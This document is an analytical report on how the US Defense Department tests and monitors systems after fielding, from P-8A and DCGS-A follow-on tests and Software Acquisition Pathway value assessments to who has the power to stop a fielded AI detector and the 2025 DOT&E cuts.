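The P-8A Poseidon is a version of Boeing's 737 airliner that the Navy uses to hunt submarines, attack ships and gather intelligence. In its initial operational test, from September 2012 to March 2013, crews flew 93 missions, some of them in fleet exercises in Guam, Britain and Japan. According to DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon*, the aircraft was about as good as the older P-3C at finding a submarine in a small area when crews already had an indication of where to look. The P-8A was not effective for surveillance and intelligence, partly because of poor radar images and trouble passing data to other forces. Software caused more than 75% of the critical failures in its mission systems.

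For this test, the Navy had also waived the requirement to search wide areas of ocean and put off installing the sensor, as DOT&E had reported earlier. DOT&E concluded that the aircraft provided only a small fraction of the submarine search that most Navy operational plans needed. The Navy announced that the aircraft was "operationally effective, operationally suitable, and ready for fleet introduction", according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy's P-8A Poseidon Maritime Patrol Aircraft passes Initial Operational Test* (2013). The two verdicts probably differ so much because DOT&E judged the aircraft against the Navy's full concept for using it, including the search that the Navy had left out of the test. In Defense Daily's *Kendall Defends P-8 Maritime Aircraft Against DOT&E, Congressional Criticism*, a member of Congress asks why the Pentagon allowed full-rate production after DOT&E's findings.

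Testers went back to the aircraft several times. The table shows the three rounds in which they checked repairs.

| Test | Repairs to check | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2014 | 17 serious deficiencies | Effective against ships with a newly fitted missile; still not effective for surveillance |
| Reported in May 2016 | 9 deficiencies | Seven corrected and one partly corrected |
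| Flights ended in December 2017 | 37 planned | 28 corrected; surveillance still limited |

The first of these tests began seven months after the initial one ended. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon* (2014) reports that the new software improved the search for ships and corrected several sensor problems, but that crews found new faults in the displays and in how the sensors worked together. The testers did not retest submarine hunting because the software contained no improvements to it. This saved flights but assumed that the other changes would not affect submarine hunting.

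Testers flew only 15 missions to check the missile and some of the repairs. That is enough to check for a fault that appears every time, such as a radar mode that cannot keep track of ships, but too few for an intermittent one. If a fault appeared on one flight in five before the repair, and the repair did nothing, the chance of 15 flights without it would be about 4%. If it appeared on one flight in 20, the chance would be 46%, so 15 flights without the fault would be very weak evidence that the repair worked. A report that lists a fault as corrected should therefore include how often it used to occur and how many times testers tried to provoke it.

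The 2016 round shows how slowly deficiencies can be corrected. DOT&E's *P-8A* (2016) describes the improvements as marginal and counts 106 operationally significant deficiencies still open. If all 28 later corrections came from that list and the list did not otherwise change, 78 deficiencies remained.

The last test found a problem that only years of use could have revealed. In the initial operational test, the P-8A had been much more reliable and easier to maintain than the P-3C. By 2018, according to DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft (MMA)*, its availability across the fleet had been declining because it needed more maintenance and spare parts were short. The Navy's supply command had been ordering some parts based on an engineering model's predictions instead of the fleet's failure records. Squadrons deployed abroad still reported fairly high readiness, but they got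 parts first, sometimes at the expense of squadrons elsewhere, so an evaluator who looked only at them would have missed the problem.

The wide-area search had the worst test history. The Navy planned an operational test of the new sensor for May 2014 but postponed it to November to fix faults found in developmental flights. The test showed an early capability that depended heavily on ocean conditions and the enemy's efforts to hide, and DOT&E (2015) judged that it fell short of the Navy's requirements. Software faults delayed the next test, due in early fiscal 2016, by about a year. Testers then could not finish the search trials because they had no submarine to act as the target. DOT&E ended its oversight of the aircraft in August 2018 but kept the sensor on its oversight list, and the Navy's testers wrote a separate plan for the remaining trials. More than five years after the initial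 test, they had still not completed trials of a capability that the aircraft was supposed to have from the start.

### An Army intelligence system

The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) is mostly software. It replaced 16 separate intelligence applications with one network for brigades. According to DOT&E (2012), it was not effective, suitable or survivable in its initial operational test. The system held its most highly classified intelligence in a separate enclave, where physical barriers and security procedures kept analysts from combining it with the rest. Many of the system's faults were also in the enclave's software.

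The Army responded by removing the enclave and demonstrating fixes for the critical security weaknesses. It called the result Release 1, which kept only the components classified Secret (DOT&E, 2014). The Pentagon approved it for full deployment. Removing a part that doesn't work is a legitimate repair, but the system also loses that part's function. Anyone comparing the conclusions of two tests should first check that both versions were meant to do the same job.

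Release 2 had a follow-on test at Fort Bliss, Texas, from 2 to 14 May 2015. This time the system was effective, but users rated its usability "low-marginal", according to DOT&E (2015). In its separate report on the test, DOT&E adds that soldiers with heavy workloads had to reboot about every 20 hours. The unit had completed three training events beforehand, which gave it time to work out how to use the system. The result is therefore good evidence for a brigade with that much preparation, but weaker evidence for one that receives the software a few weeks before it deploys.

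The system was still not survivable against cyberattack. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) attributes this to the vulnerability of the Army network on which it ran. The programme manager could not have fixed that vulnerability alone, even by improving the software. Evaluators should report such faults to whoever runs the network, or they may remain unfixed on the programme's list indefinitely.

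Three years passed between the two tests, longer than for the P-8A, even though software is easier to change than an aircraft.

### How often follow-on tests slip

Individual cases such as the P-8A show that planned follow-on tests sometimes start late, shrink or never take place, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often this happens. Someone could probably compile one from DOT&E's annual reports, which under the U.S. Code are meant to compare each programme's testing with its approved plan.

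The nearest thing to a survey is a series of Inspector General audits of nine Navy programmes. They concern requirements that programmes leave out of initial operational testing, a common reason questions are left for follow-on tests. In the first audit, covering the P-8A and two other programmes, DoD OIG found that managers had not requested waivers for two programmes that failed to meet all the conditions for starting the test. In the second, DoD OIG (2015) found that the managers of a missile and an identification system had not requested deferrals for 23 requirements they were postponing. The third, DoD OIG's *Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command and Overall Navy Needs to Improve* (2015), calls in its title for better management of such requests across the Navy.

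Nine programmes from one service, more than a decade ago, are not enough to estimate how often programmes omit deferral requests. The missing requests still matter to anyone who relies on later testing, because a formal deferral records the open question and lets a reviewer check later whether anyone answered it. Without the request, the follow-on test may omit the question without anyone noticing.

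### What would work for a model updated every month

The P-8A had four follow-on tests between October 2013 and May 2018, including the first trial of the search sensor. A model updated monthly would have gone through about 55 versions in that time, or roughly 14 for each test. The pace was slow mainly because the Navy's software and sensor were late, and more frequent tests would mostly have confirmed that the same things did not work. A contractor can retrain a detector in weeks, so testing could easily become the bottleneck for detectors.

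The deadline for test plans is one obstacle. DOT&E normally wants the final plan 30 days before a test starts, although the parties can agree on a different period. Thirty days is the whole interval between monthly releases, so the test agency would have to get one plan approved for a year of releases, with the footage, scoring rules and pass marks already settled. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) calls for updating a programme's overall test strategy after major changes, including capability updates, so the plan should also define which releases count as major.

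The test agency can remain independent under this arrangement by running each release on its withheld footage, without sending anyone to a range. It can also keep the configuration fixed by testing the exact file that units will install and reporting its version number. DOT&E did this for the P-8A, tying its findings to particular software releases. Each year DOT&E also listed its earlier recommendations and said whether the Navy had made progress on them. This practice is worth copying because it takes almost no effort and shows which recommendations have been neglected.

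Methods for checking repairs need to change more, because a retrained detector may miss vehicles that the old version found. Suppose testers have logged 200 vehicles parked at the edge of a wood, and the old version finds 100 of them. The contractor reports a fix, and the new version finds 30 of the missed vehicles but misses 30 that the old version found. An evaluator who replays only the 100 earlier misses will record 30 corrections and no new failures. The check should cover all 200 vehicles or, better, a new set filmed at the edges of other woods, since the contractor may have trained on the examples in the fault report.

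Full field trials would still be necessary to see how analysts work with the detector, but only once or twice a year, or when one of the programme's triggers occurs. Between trials, evidence from replayed footage would have to support each release, and each update would move the version in use further from the last one tested in the field.

Early fielding reports may be the most useful model for these months, because DOT&E writes them when the evidence is incomplete. A one-page version for each release could state what the test agency had tested, what it had found, which faults remained open and which version last went through a field trial. The agency should deliver this page before units install the release, since current law allows an early fielding report to arrive after troops have the system. The value assessments required of software programmes would not replace it, because they judge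 whether users got their money's worth. Someone would also need the authority to hold back a release because of what the page reported, and no existing procedure gives testers that authority.

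## Testing and value assessments on the Software Acquisition Pathway

Value assessments are part of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's process for buying software that developers deliver in frequent releases. The pathway's rules are probably the closest the Pentagon has come to making the continuum binding policy. Testers join during planning, developers test each build automatically, and users keep judging the software after they receive it. Only some of these steps show whether the software works in a mission, and value assessments do not.

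### The rules and the 2025 order

DoD's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), usually cited as DoD Instruction 5000.87, sets out the pathway. It was still in force in early September 2026, when DoW's official list of instructions listed it with its original date and no changes. Parts of it are out of date. For example, it exempts programmes from the Pentagon's old process for approving requirements, which, according to DAU, the department replaced in January 2026. A newer DoD instruction on modernising software, effective 8 September 2026, has a section titled "Verifiable Assurance as a Condition for Operation". Programme offices should check what that section adds before they plan their tests.

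The Software Acquisition Pathway is one of six pathways in the Pentagon's acquisition framework, as JD Supra's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements* explains. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the default for software. His memorandum directs the whole department to adopt it as the "preferred pathway" for software development in business and weapon systems, according to AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*, which dates the memorandum to February. PubKGroup's *Hegseth Mandates Streamlined Software Acquisition Approach in New Memo* says new programmes must also use the department's existing authorities for buying commercial products. "Preferred" seems to allow exceptions, and under the 2020 instruction the Pentagon's acquisition chief can move a programme to another pathway if this one is unsuitable.

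The order affects testing because a pathway programme does not count as a major defence acquisition programme, whatever its cost. The legal gate before full-rate production applies to major programmes, so less software will probably reach it as more moves to the pathway. DOT&E keeps its usual role for pathway programmes on its oversight list.

### From planning to the first release

The planning phase ends when the decision authority confirms that five approved documents are in place: a capability needs statement, a user agreement, an acquisition strategy, a cost estimate and a test strategy. The capability needs statement describes what users lack, which for the vehicle detector might be a way to search more video than analysts can watch. The user agreement is between the programme manager and the sponsor, the official who argues for users' needs and the funding to meet them. In it, the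 sponsor commits users' time to the programme, and the two agree on who decides whether a release is ready for operations.

The test strategy names the independent test organisations and brings them into the work early. It also lists the results that developers, testers and security officials will share, and describes how testers will judge the software's performance, reliability and effectiveness. DoD also wants programmes to negotiate for source code, build procedures, test results and datasets where practicable. For the detector, these negotiations are the time to secure the right to keep and rerun old versions.

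In the execution phase, developers first build a minimum viable product, an early version that users try and comment on. The detector's minimum viable product might run only on recorded video and find only lorries. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Chapter 5*, a guidebook chapter on the pathway, notes that this version is not meant for operations. The first version fit for operations is called the minimum viable capability release, though a good enough minimum viable product can serve as both. The release must reach an operational environment within a year of the programme first committing money to the software, after an "appropriate operational test". The programme must then deliver new capabilities at least once a year.

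If the detector's contractor needs eight months of the year to collect footage and train a model, only four months remain for developmental tests, repairs, a field trial with 400 logged vehicles and the report. The test agency would have to book the range before anyone knew whether the model worked.

Software built into a weapon or vehicle follows the schedule of the larger system. The detector runs on a ground station, so it would probably take the ordinary route for applications on commercial hardware. If the contractor moved the detector into the drone, the test strategy would also need an assessment of safety-critical risks.

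### The automated pipeline

Each new version of the software passes through a pipeline of largely automated steps that build it, test it and prepare it for delivery. DoD Manual 5000.96, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), lists the tests for each phase. A mandatory check, which DoD calls a control gate, separates each phase from the next and can be automated or done by a person.

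| Phase | Main tests | What passing the gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Agreement on what counts as finished; analysis of which faults would most endanger the mission | Writing code |
| Develop and build | Tests of individual pieces of code; regression tests; a search for vulnerable open-source parts | Moving to a test environment |
| Test and release | Tests of the whole system and its links to others; an early operational assessment | Moving to a rehearsal environment |
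| Deliver | Heavy loads; acceptance by users; another operational assessment | Moving to the live environment |
| Deploy | Initial or follow-on operational test; interoperability certificate; cyberattack tests | Giving the release to users |
| Operate | Monitoring; value assessment | Continued use and new versions |

If the contractor owns the pipeline, it runs many of the tests in the middle phases. Under the manual, it must send the results to a shared repository in near real time. This should address an old complaint that testers withheld their findings until someone signed the report.

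The pipeline was designed for ordinary software, and its unit tests check the code that programmers wrote. Retraining the detector may change only the file of weights, so all of those tests could pass even if the detector gets worse at finding armoured carriers. The programme therefore has to add tests of the model itself, such as replaying withheld footage.

Automation also makes it tempting to run that replay too often. Suppose the contractor submits 20 builds before a release, each with a true recall of exactly 80%, and a government server scores them on the same 400 vehicles. Each build has just under a 5% chance of finding the 334 vehicles needed to pass. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one build passed would be about 60%. Similar builds tend to miss the same vehicles, so the real chance is lower, but still higher than the 5% that the planners intended. The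 planners could allow one or two scored submissions per release and have the contractor test its other builds on its own footage.

Before software runs on a military network, an official must accept the security risk and grant an authority to operate. If every release needed a fresh review, monthly releases would be delayed. Under a continuous authority to operate, the team builds security checks into development and monitors the software in use. DoD considers authorisation "nearly guaranteed" for a finished release if the team does this properly. But the authorisation covers only security, so a detector that missed half the lorries could still be authorised. Under the 2024 manual, the security process does not replace operational testing.

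### Operational tests at release speed

Automated tests cannot show whether a tired analyst notices a box on the screen. DoD therefore requires the service test agency to run an independent operational test whenever the pipeline's data are not enough to judge how the software performs with trained users, in realistic conditions and under enemy interference. The agency reuses the pipeline's results and tests what they do not cover. The test strategy must also include mission-scenario tests in a representative environment for each release.

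The guidebook is less demanding about later releases. The first fielded release gets an initial operational test, and the test agency then matches the size of each later test to the risk. DoD expects programmes to spend most of their lives after that first release. DOT&E approves the risk assessment for programmes on its list. The manual and the guidebook are compatible if a small change can have a small test. A release that changes the colour of the detector's boxes might need one analyst for an hour, whereas a retrained model would need the fuller checks already described for updates.

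Operational testers must also confirm under realistic conditions that a unit can return to the previous version of the software. The manual advises that contracts require the contractor to repair mission-critical faults before users receive it.

Some of its other provisions are weaker. Test agencies are to work inside development teams only "as resources allow", so an agency with five programmes and two analysts could comply without placing anyone on a team. The testers' findings inform the decision to deploy a release but do not block it, and the programme manager, who is responsible for the schedule, makes that decision.

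### Who scores a value assessment, and on what

DoD requires a value assessment at least once a year after fielding. The sponsor and users judge whether the mission improvements were timely and worth the software's past and future costs. Test results "should" inform this judgement, so an assessment that uses none would still meet the requirement.

DAU's official guidance page, *Value Assessment*, suggests more frequent, shorter assessments at demonstrations or releases. The sponsor and the programme office negotiate the timing. DAU has found that the programme office usually starts the process and then gathers users' opinions. It therefore often organises the review of its own work, though a sponsor can take over.

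Programmes choose their own measures. The ones DAU suggests include:

- **Effect on the mission:** for example, more accurate reports
- **Savings:** money, operators, effort or equipment
- **Trouble reports:** how many users file, and how serious the faults are
- **Development speed and quality:** how often releases arrive, and how many fail
- **Adoption and satisfaction:** how many units use the software, and how much they like it

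One measure of satisfaction is the net promoter score. Users rate from 1 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the software. The score is the share of respondents who answer 9 or 10 minus the share who answer 6 or less.

The assessment ends in an overall rating, for which DAU offers these definitions, though programmes can write more detailed ones:

| Rating | Suggested definition |
|---|---|
| Exceptional Value | Exceeded expectations in all areas |
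| High Value | Exceeded expectations in one or more areas |
| Moderate Value | Met most expectations |
| Low Value | Met some expectations |
| No Value | Met none |

These definitions overlap. A programme that exceeded its expectations in one area and failed in nine others would qualify for both High and Low Value. DAU's own examples are also generous. In one, a programme earned Moderate Value although it delivered four releases a year instead of the planned six, and 10% of its changes failed when the goal was below 6%. In another, a rise in user satisfaction from 63% to 72% earned Exceptional Value, although the example sets no goal.

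Under the instruction, a poor score has no automatic consequence. The decision authority, the sponsor and the programme manager use the assessment to judge progress, revise strategies and designs, and inform funding decisions. They should also review the needs statement at least as often as the assessment is done. A programme rated No Value could lose its funding, but it need not stop, retest or withdraw anything. Programmes also send data to the Pentagon's acquisition office every six months, and DAU's five ratings come from the format for those reports. DoD allows the office to use the data only to monitor how well the pathway works, not to oversee individual programmes.

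### A detector that users like and that fails its requirement

Suppose a drone company's 40 analysts have used the vehicle detector for a year, and the sponsor scores it on four measures:

| Measure | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that contain a vehicle | 85% | 91% |
| Time to report a vehicle | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Analysts who use the detector | 30 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Net promoter score | 40% | 55% |

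The last figure is (26 − 4) / 40, since 26 of the 40 analysts answered 9 or 10, ten answered 7 or 8, and four answered 6 or less. The detector exceeded every goal, so it is rated Exceptional Value.

In the same month, the test agency runs a field trial with 400 logged vehicles, and the detector finds 292 of them, or 73%. The 95% range is about 69% to 77%, so the detector almost certainly misses its 80% requirement.

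Both results can be right. The analysts are comparing the detector with their own unaided work. If they used to find 55 of every 100 vehicles, a detector that finds 73 is an improvement, and they have good reason to recommend it. But they can't see the vehicles it misses, whereas in the trial the opposing force had logged all 108 that it missed. The 80% requirement also doesn't depend on how well the analysts did before. Headquarters may have chosen it because it plans to use the detector's reports to route convoys.

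A value assessment therefore cannot serve as an effectiveness test, even when users answer honestly. DoD Manual 5000.96 places the operational test in the deploy phase, where independent testers determine whether the software is effective. The programme manager and the users conduct the value assessment afterwards, in the operate phase. Effective software can also receive a low value rating. For example, a company that rarely flies might give a Low Value rating to a detector that finds 88% of vehicles, because the licence costs more than the help is worth.

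The sponsor could add recall as a fifth measure, using figures from random audits. Under DAU's suggested definitions, the detector's rating would then fall only from Exceptional to High, because it still exceeded expectations in four areas. It would be better to report any missed requirement separately and cap the overall rating at Low until a new test shows the requirement has been met. The programme would have to agree on that rule before the first assessment.

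### What the pathway leaves out for AI

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), a preprint from June, examines how well the pathway's guidance fits AI by taking two invented programmes through the planning phase. One combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and runs on equipment near the front with poor communications. The other, which serves as a control, is ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. The control helps separate gaps caused by the AI, which would appear only in the first programme, from general weaknesses of the pathway, which would appear in both.

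For each of five concerns, they looked for the guidance a programme team would have to follow and graded it explicit, partial or absent. To count as explicit, guidance had to give the team something definite, such as a duty, a decision trigger or required content. For the targeting programme, the grades were:

| Concern | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Nothing essential, if the team also finds the AI office's separate guidance |
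| Data and data rights | Partial | Rules on where training data came from, labelling quality and dataset versions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Criteria for detecting drift, and triggers for retraining and renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review that checks it |

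The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, so the gaps come mainly from the AI. The lifecycle gap matters most for continuous evaluation. Lugo and Davis warn that a team may treat a retrained model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. They propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, in which the plan for supporting fielded software would have to state what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval.

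These grades are the judgements of one researcher, the only one of the two with direct experience of defence purchasing, so a second expert might not agree with them. The study stops before execution, when models drift, and a real programme might fill the gaps with local rules. Lugo and Davis also describe the value assessment as a planning document, although the instruction places it after fielding.

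The paper's table of governing documents also omits DOT&E's December 2024 manuals. The AI manual already requires criteria for new tests, though it sets no numerical values for them, so the gap is smaller than the paper reports but still exists.

### Whether it works as a continuum

The case for the pathway is that it already requires much of what Collins and Senechal asked for. GAO also found more of leading companies' practices in the software rules than in the rules for most weapons spending. DoD argues that rapid, iterative development reduces cost, obsolescence and risk. DAU quotes an early pilot, the Information Screening and Delivery System, which credited short development cycles with cutting the average time to capture feedback from three years to ten months. That is a large gain of the kind the pathway should produce, but the programme reported it itself, and it shows faster feedback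 rather than better software.

Critics mostly doubt that programmes do what the rules describe. Lugo and Davis cite a GAO finding that programmes had adopted the newer software practices inconsistently. They also cite others who blame old certification procedures, entrenched business habits and a shortage of skilled staff, or who argue that the pathway suits only some programmes. If it does suit only some, making it the default for all software will bring in programmes that are badly prepared for it. A team without automated tests or committed users could still meet the one-year deadline by fielding software that nobody has tested properly.

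Better data could narrow this disagreement because it is about practice. The most useful figure would be the share of pathway programmes that had an independent operational test before their first release and again after a major change. The acquisition office already collects reports from programmes twice a year, so it could also ask each one for the date and result of its last operational test. It could then publish how often software that users rated highly had failed that test.

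## Who decides whether a fielded system stays in use

Suppose a test agency reports that the vehicle detector, which five drone companies now use, finds 73% of vehicles instead of the required 80%. Officials could let the companies keep using it, restrict its use, install a new version or withdraw it, but the report does not oblige them to do anything. In the United States, different people make these decisions, and those likely to learn of the problem first have the least power to act on it.

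A fielded system usually stays in use without anyone deciding that it should. On the software pathway, the sponsor and users assess the detector's value every year, but the companies can keep using it whatever the rating.

The decision authority can restrict the detector's use, for example by approving it for bare ground only. A commander can also forbid a use, but only within the units they command. If one company commander forbids using the detector to clear routes, the other four companies can still use it for that.

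Updates are mainly the programme manager's decision. A security official must also authorise the software to run on the network. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may be able to change it without asking either of them.

The decision authority or the service that owns the detector decides whether to withdraw it from every unit. They can order units to stop using it or end funding for its support.

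### The powers to test, see data, report and stop

An office that "oversees" a system may have any of four powers over it. The table shows who has each power once a system like the detector is in use.

| Who | Test | See data | Report | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Plans and pays for tests | Whatever the contract allows | To the decision authority | Can hold back a release or reissue an old one |
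| Decision authority | Can ask for tests | What others send | To superiors in the department | Yes, but bad results create no duty to act |
| Service test agency | Runs operational tests | Test data; units' records by arrangement | Its own test report | No |
| DOT&E | Approves and observes tests of listed programmes | Any department record it needs | To the Secretary and Congress | No |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Issues guidance on testing AI | What the services and agencies share | To the under secretary for research | No |
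| Security authorising official | Reviews security tests | Security monitoring | To superiors in the department | Probably, on security grounds |
| Commander | Informal trials | Own units' records | Up the chain of command | Own units only |
| Vendor | Tests its own model | Whatever the contract allows | To the programme office | In practice, if the model runs on its servers |

The security official who grants a system's authority to operate can presumably stop its use by refusing to renew that authority. This power would not help if the system were missing vehicles, because the authorisation covers only security.

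DOT&E has the strongest legal position of the offices that evaluate weapons. Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints its director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for removing one. The director can give views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval, send observers to any operational test, and see any department record the job requires. But if an operational test of a major weapon raises a safety concern, the director's duty is to make sure the programme manager hears about it in time to consider it, and the programme manager may then carry on.

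The director can also designate a smaller programme as a major one, which makes an approved test plan and an independent report legally required. DOT&E's choice of programmes to oversee therefore largely determines which smaller systems get an independent report.

By 31 January each year, the DOT&E director must send Congress a report on the past year's testing, including an assessment of any waivers and departures from approved test plans. If the report is classified or controlled, Congress must also receive a version that is neither. The law does not require DOT&E to publish that version, so the office could remove its reports from its public website without breaking this rule.

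### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets extra rules for weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must approve fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including those that engage only targets an operator has chosen, and supervised defences that shoot at incoming attacks on a base or ship.

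Before fielding, the three officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures. The service or agency that owns the weapon monitors these changes in coordination with DOT&E and the under secretary for research. DOT&E sets the standards for collecting data after fielding. Changes made to the weapon after the initial operational test need new testing to show that critical safety features still work.

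A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those previously approved. The directive doesn't specify who decides whether a difference is substantial. A working group that includes the policy, legal, testing and AI offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service, agency or the special operations command asks.

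It is also unclear how the rule applies to weapons that nobody has modified. Suppose the officials approve a weapon that targets armoured vehicles, and a year later the enemy learns to make farm tractors look like them. The software is the same, so the owner could argue that the weapon is not a modified version. The monitoring rule would still call for more testing, but it doesn't require the owner to stop using the weapon in the meantime. The directive also doesn't give the approval an expiry date or describe how the three officials could withdraw it. Their rank may well give them that power, but no procedure would bring the question back to them.

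Commanders have the clearest duty after fielding. The directive requires the heads of the combatant commands, who direct forces in each region or mission, to use these weapons only in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval. A commander who learns about the disguised tractors might therefore have to stop using the weapon against that enemy. To judge this, the commander would need to know what the tests covered and what has changed since.

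The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole in the directive. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, which was introduced in 2012. That statement concerns the previous version of the directive, and reviews may have taken place since.

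The directive's rules don't cover the vehicle detector, because they exclude unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. A commander might order a strike based on the detector's boxes, but as long as a person chooses the target, the software needs no senior approval under these rules.

### Who could stop the detector in the snow

Suppose all five companies move north and the detector's recall falls to 73%. The labellers who audit the video each week notice first and tell the programme office. The office can't hold back a release, because the software hasn't changed. It asks the contractor to retrain the detector, which will take four months.

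The test agency could measure the drop in performance properly if the programme office paid for a trial. The detector may not be on DOT&E's oversight list. The Chief Digital and AI Office could advise on monitoring. The company commanders could switch the detector off, but they see only the boxes it draws, most of which are correct, and nobody is required to send them the audit. The decision authority could restrict the detector everywhere that afternoon, but it may not hear of the problem until the next value assessment. The detector is therefore still used to clear roads, although everyone has followed the rules.

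The Secretary of Defense could order every unit to switch the system off, but nobody has the evidence, the power and a duty to act all at once. According to Military Times (2026), Representative Don Bacon made a similar but broader complaint at a hearing on military AI in May 2025, saying the department often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

If a system's model runs on a vendor's servers, the system may stop when no official wants it to. The vendor could retire the version that testers examined, or enforce terms that forbid a use the military considers lawful. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the Pentagon's January AI strategy calls for models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 deals with changes made without the government's approval.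 These measures limit what vendors can do to a system in use, but they do not settle which official should stop one that works badly.

### The cuts to DOT&E

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions the law does not require and cut its staff. GAO's June 2026 audit and press accounts of it give the staffing numbers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025; 45 by January 2026 |
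| Posts in land warfare | 19 | 5 |
| Posts in air warfare | 14 | 6 |
| Posts in cyber assessment | 10 | 9 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

The total of 126 posts comes from the press accounts. GAO's breakdown by area adds up to 89 for May 2025, perhaps because it omits directorates that the reorganisation abolished. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled when the order came.

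The oversight list shrank by about a third and authorised civilian posts by almost two-thirds, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two to almost four. That ratio excludes military staff and contractors and includes some administrative posts. But officers who assess individual weapons also told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. Some of the 92 programmes that left the list did so for reasons other than the cuts. They had finished testing, merged or ended, or DOT&E had decided that they no longer needed oversight.

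The rapid prototyping route has the least coverage. Military Times (2026) reports that DOT&E's list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route in February 2026, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services might choose the route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, but this was not a finding. GAO did not identify a system that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts.

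The audit also shows that a legal right to data does not always secure access to it. DOT&E kept its right to see any record in the department, but much of the test data sits in a repository that the Institute for Defense Analyses runs under contract. GAO found that DOT&E's access to test data was disrupted for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff work on classified programmes.

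Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that did not help deploy the best systems quickly, and that the change would save $300 million a year. That is more than $3 million for each of the 96 posts initially abolished, so most of the saving would have to come from contracts. The order also ended contractor support within seven days. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging".

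DOT&E never had the power to stop a fielded system. The cuts to the office reduced the number of systems that someone outside the programme reports on, so an official who can stop a system is less likely to hear that it needs to be stopped.

### Later orders, and what Congress might change

In November 2025 Hegseth announced a broader overhaul, in which portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers and the acquisition system would be renamed the Warfighting Acquisition System. He said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He argued that troops are in danger while they wait for equipment, so the department should accept more risk of buying something flawed. That is a serious argument about when to field a system, but it works less well as an argument for loose control afterwards, because a flaw that nobody finds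 after fielding becomes an operational risk.

The Barrier Removal Board, a monthly board created by the January 2026 AI strategy, cannot waive DOT&E's access to records or its approval of plans for major programmes, because both are set by statute. It could presumably waive the monitoring rules for AI and the senior review of autonomous weapons, which are only department policy. The rules that apply after fielding are therefore easier to set aside than those that apply before full production.

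GAO made no formal recommendations in June but raised questions for Congress, including whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee rapid prototyping programmes and other programmes outside the major category. It also raised the office's authority over its own staffing and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data. Changes in these areas would affect who tests, sees data and reports, but would not give anyone the power to stop a system. Congress had also given DOT&E 60 days from the 2026 appropriations act becoming law to report on how the reorganisation affected testing. DOT&E missed that deadline and had still not reported by May 2026.

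Congress has written one requirement to monitor AI in service. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a section of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation bill that requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the performance of their AI, including its efficacy and safety. Toh points out that the section's effect depends on whether agencies turn these general criteria into concrete specifications. The section would cover the vehicle detector only if an intelligence agency ran it.

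### Ten projects and their monitoring

The Chief Digital and AI Office has primary responsibility for the Pentagon's AI policy, but the services and agencies carry it out. The office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the under secretary for research. Some analysts feared the move would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, disagreed, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office concentrate on delivering capabilities and work more quickly. The office could deliver faster and still have less standing to object. Unlike DOT&E's director, its head has no statutory right to go directly to the Secretary.

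GAO's October audit examined how the services and agencies were following the department's six tenets of responsible AI, which include monitoring systems in use. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026), GAO surveyed ten components about one selected project each. The projects included software that identifies targets, processes surveillance or supports tactical decisions. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

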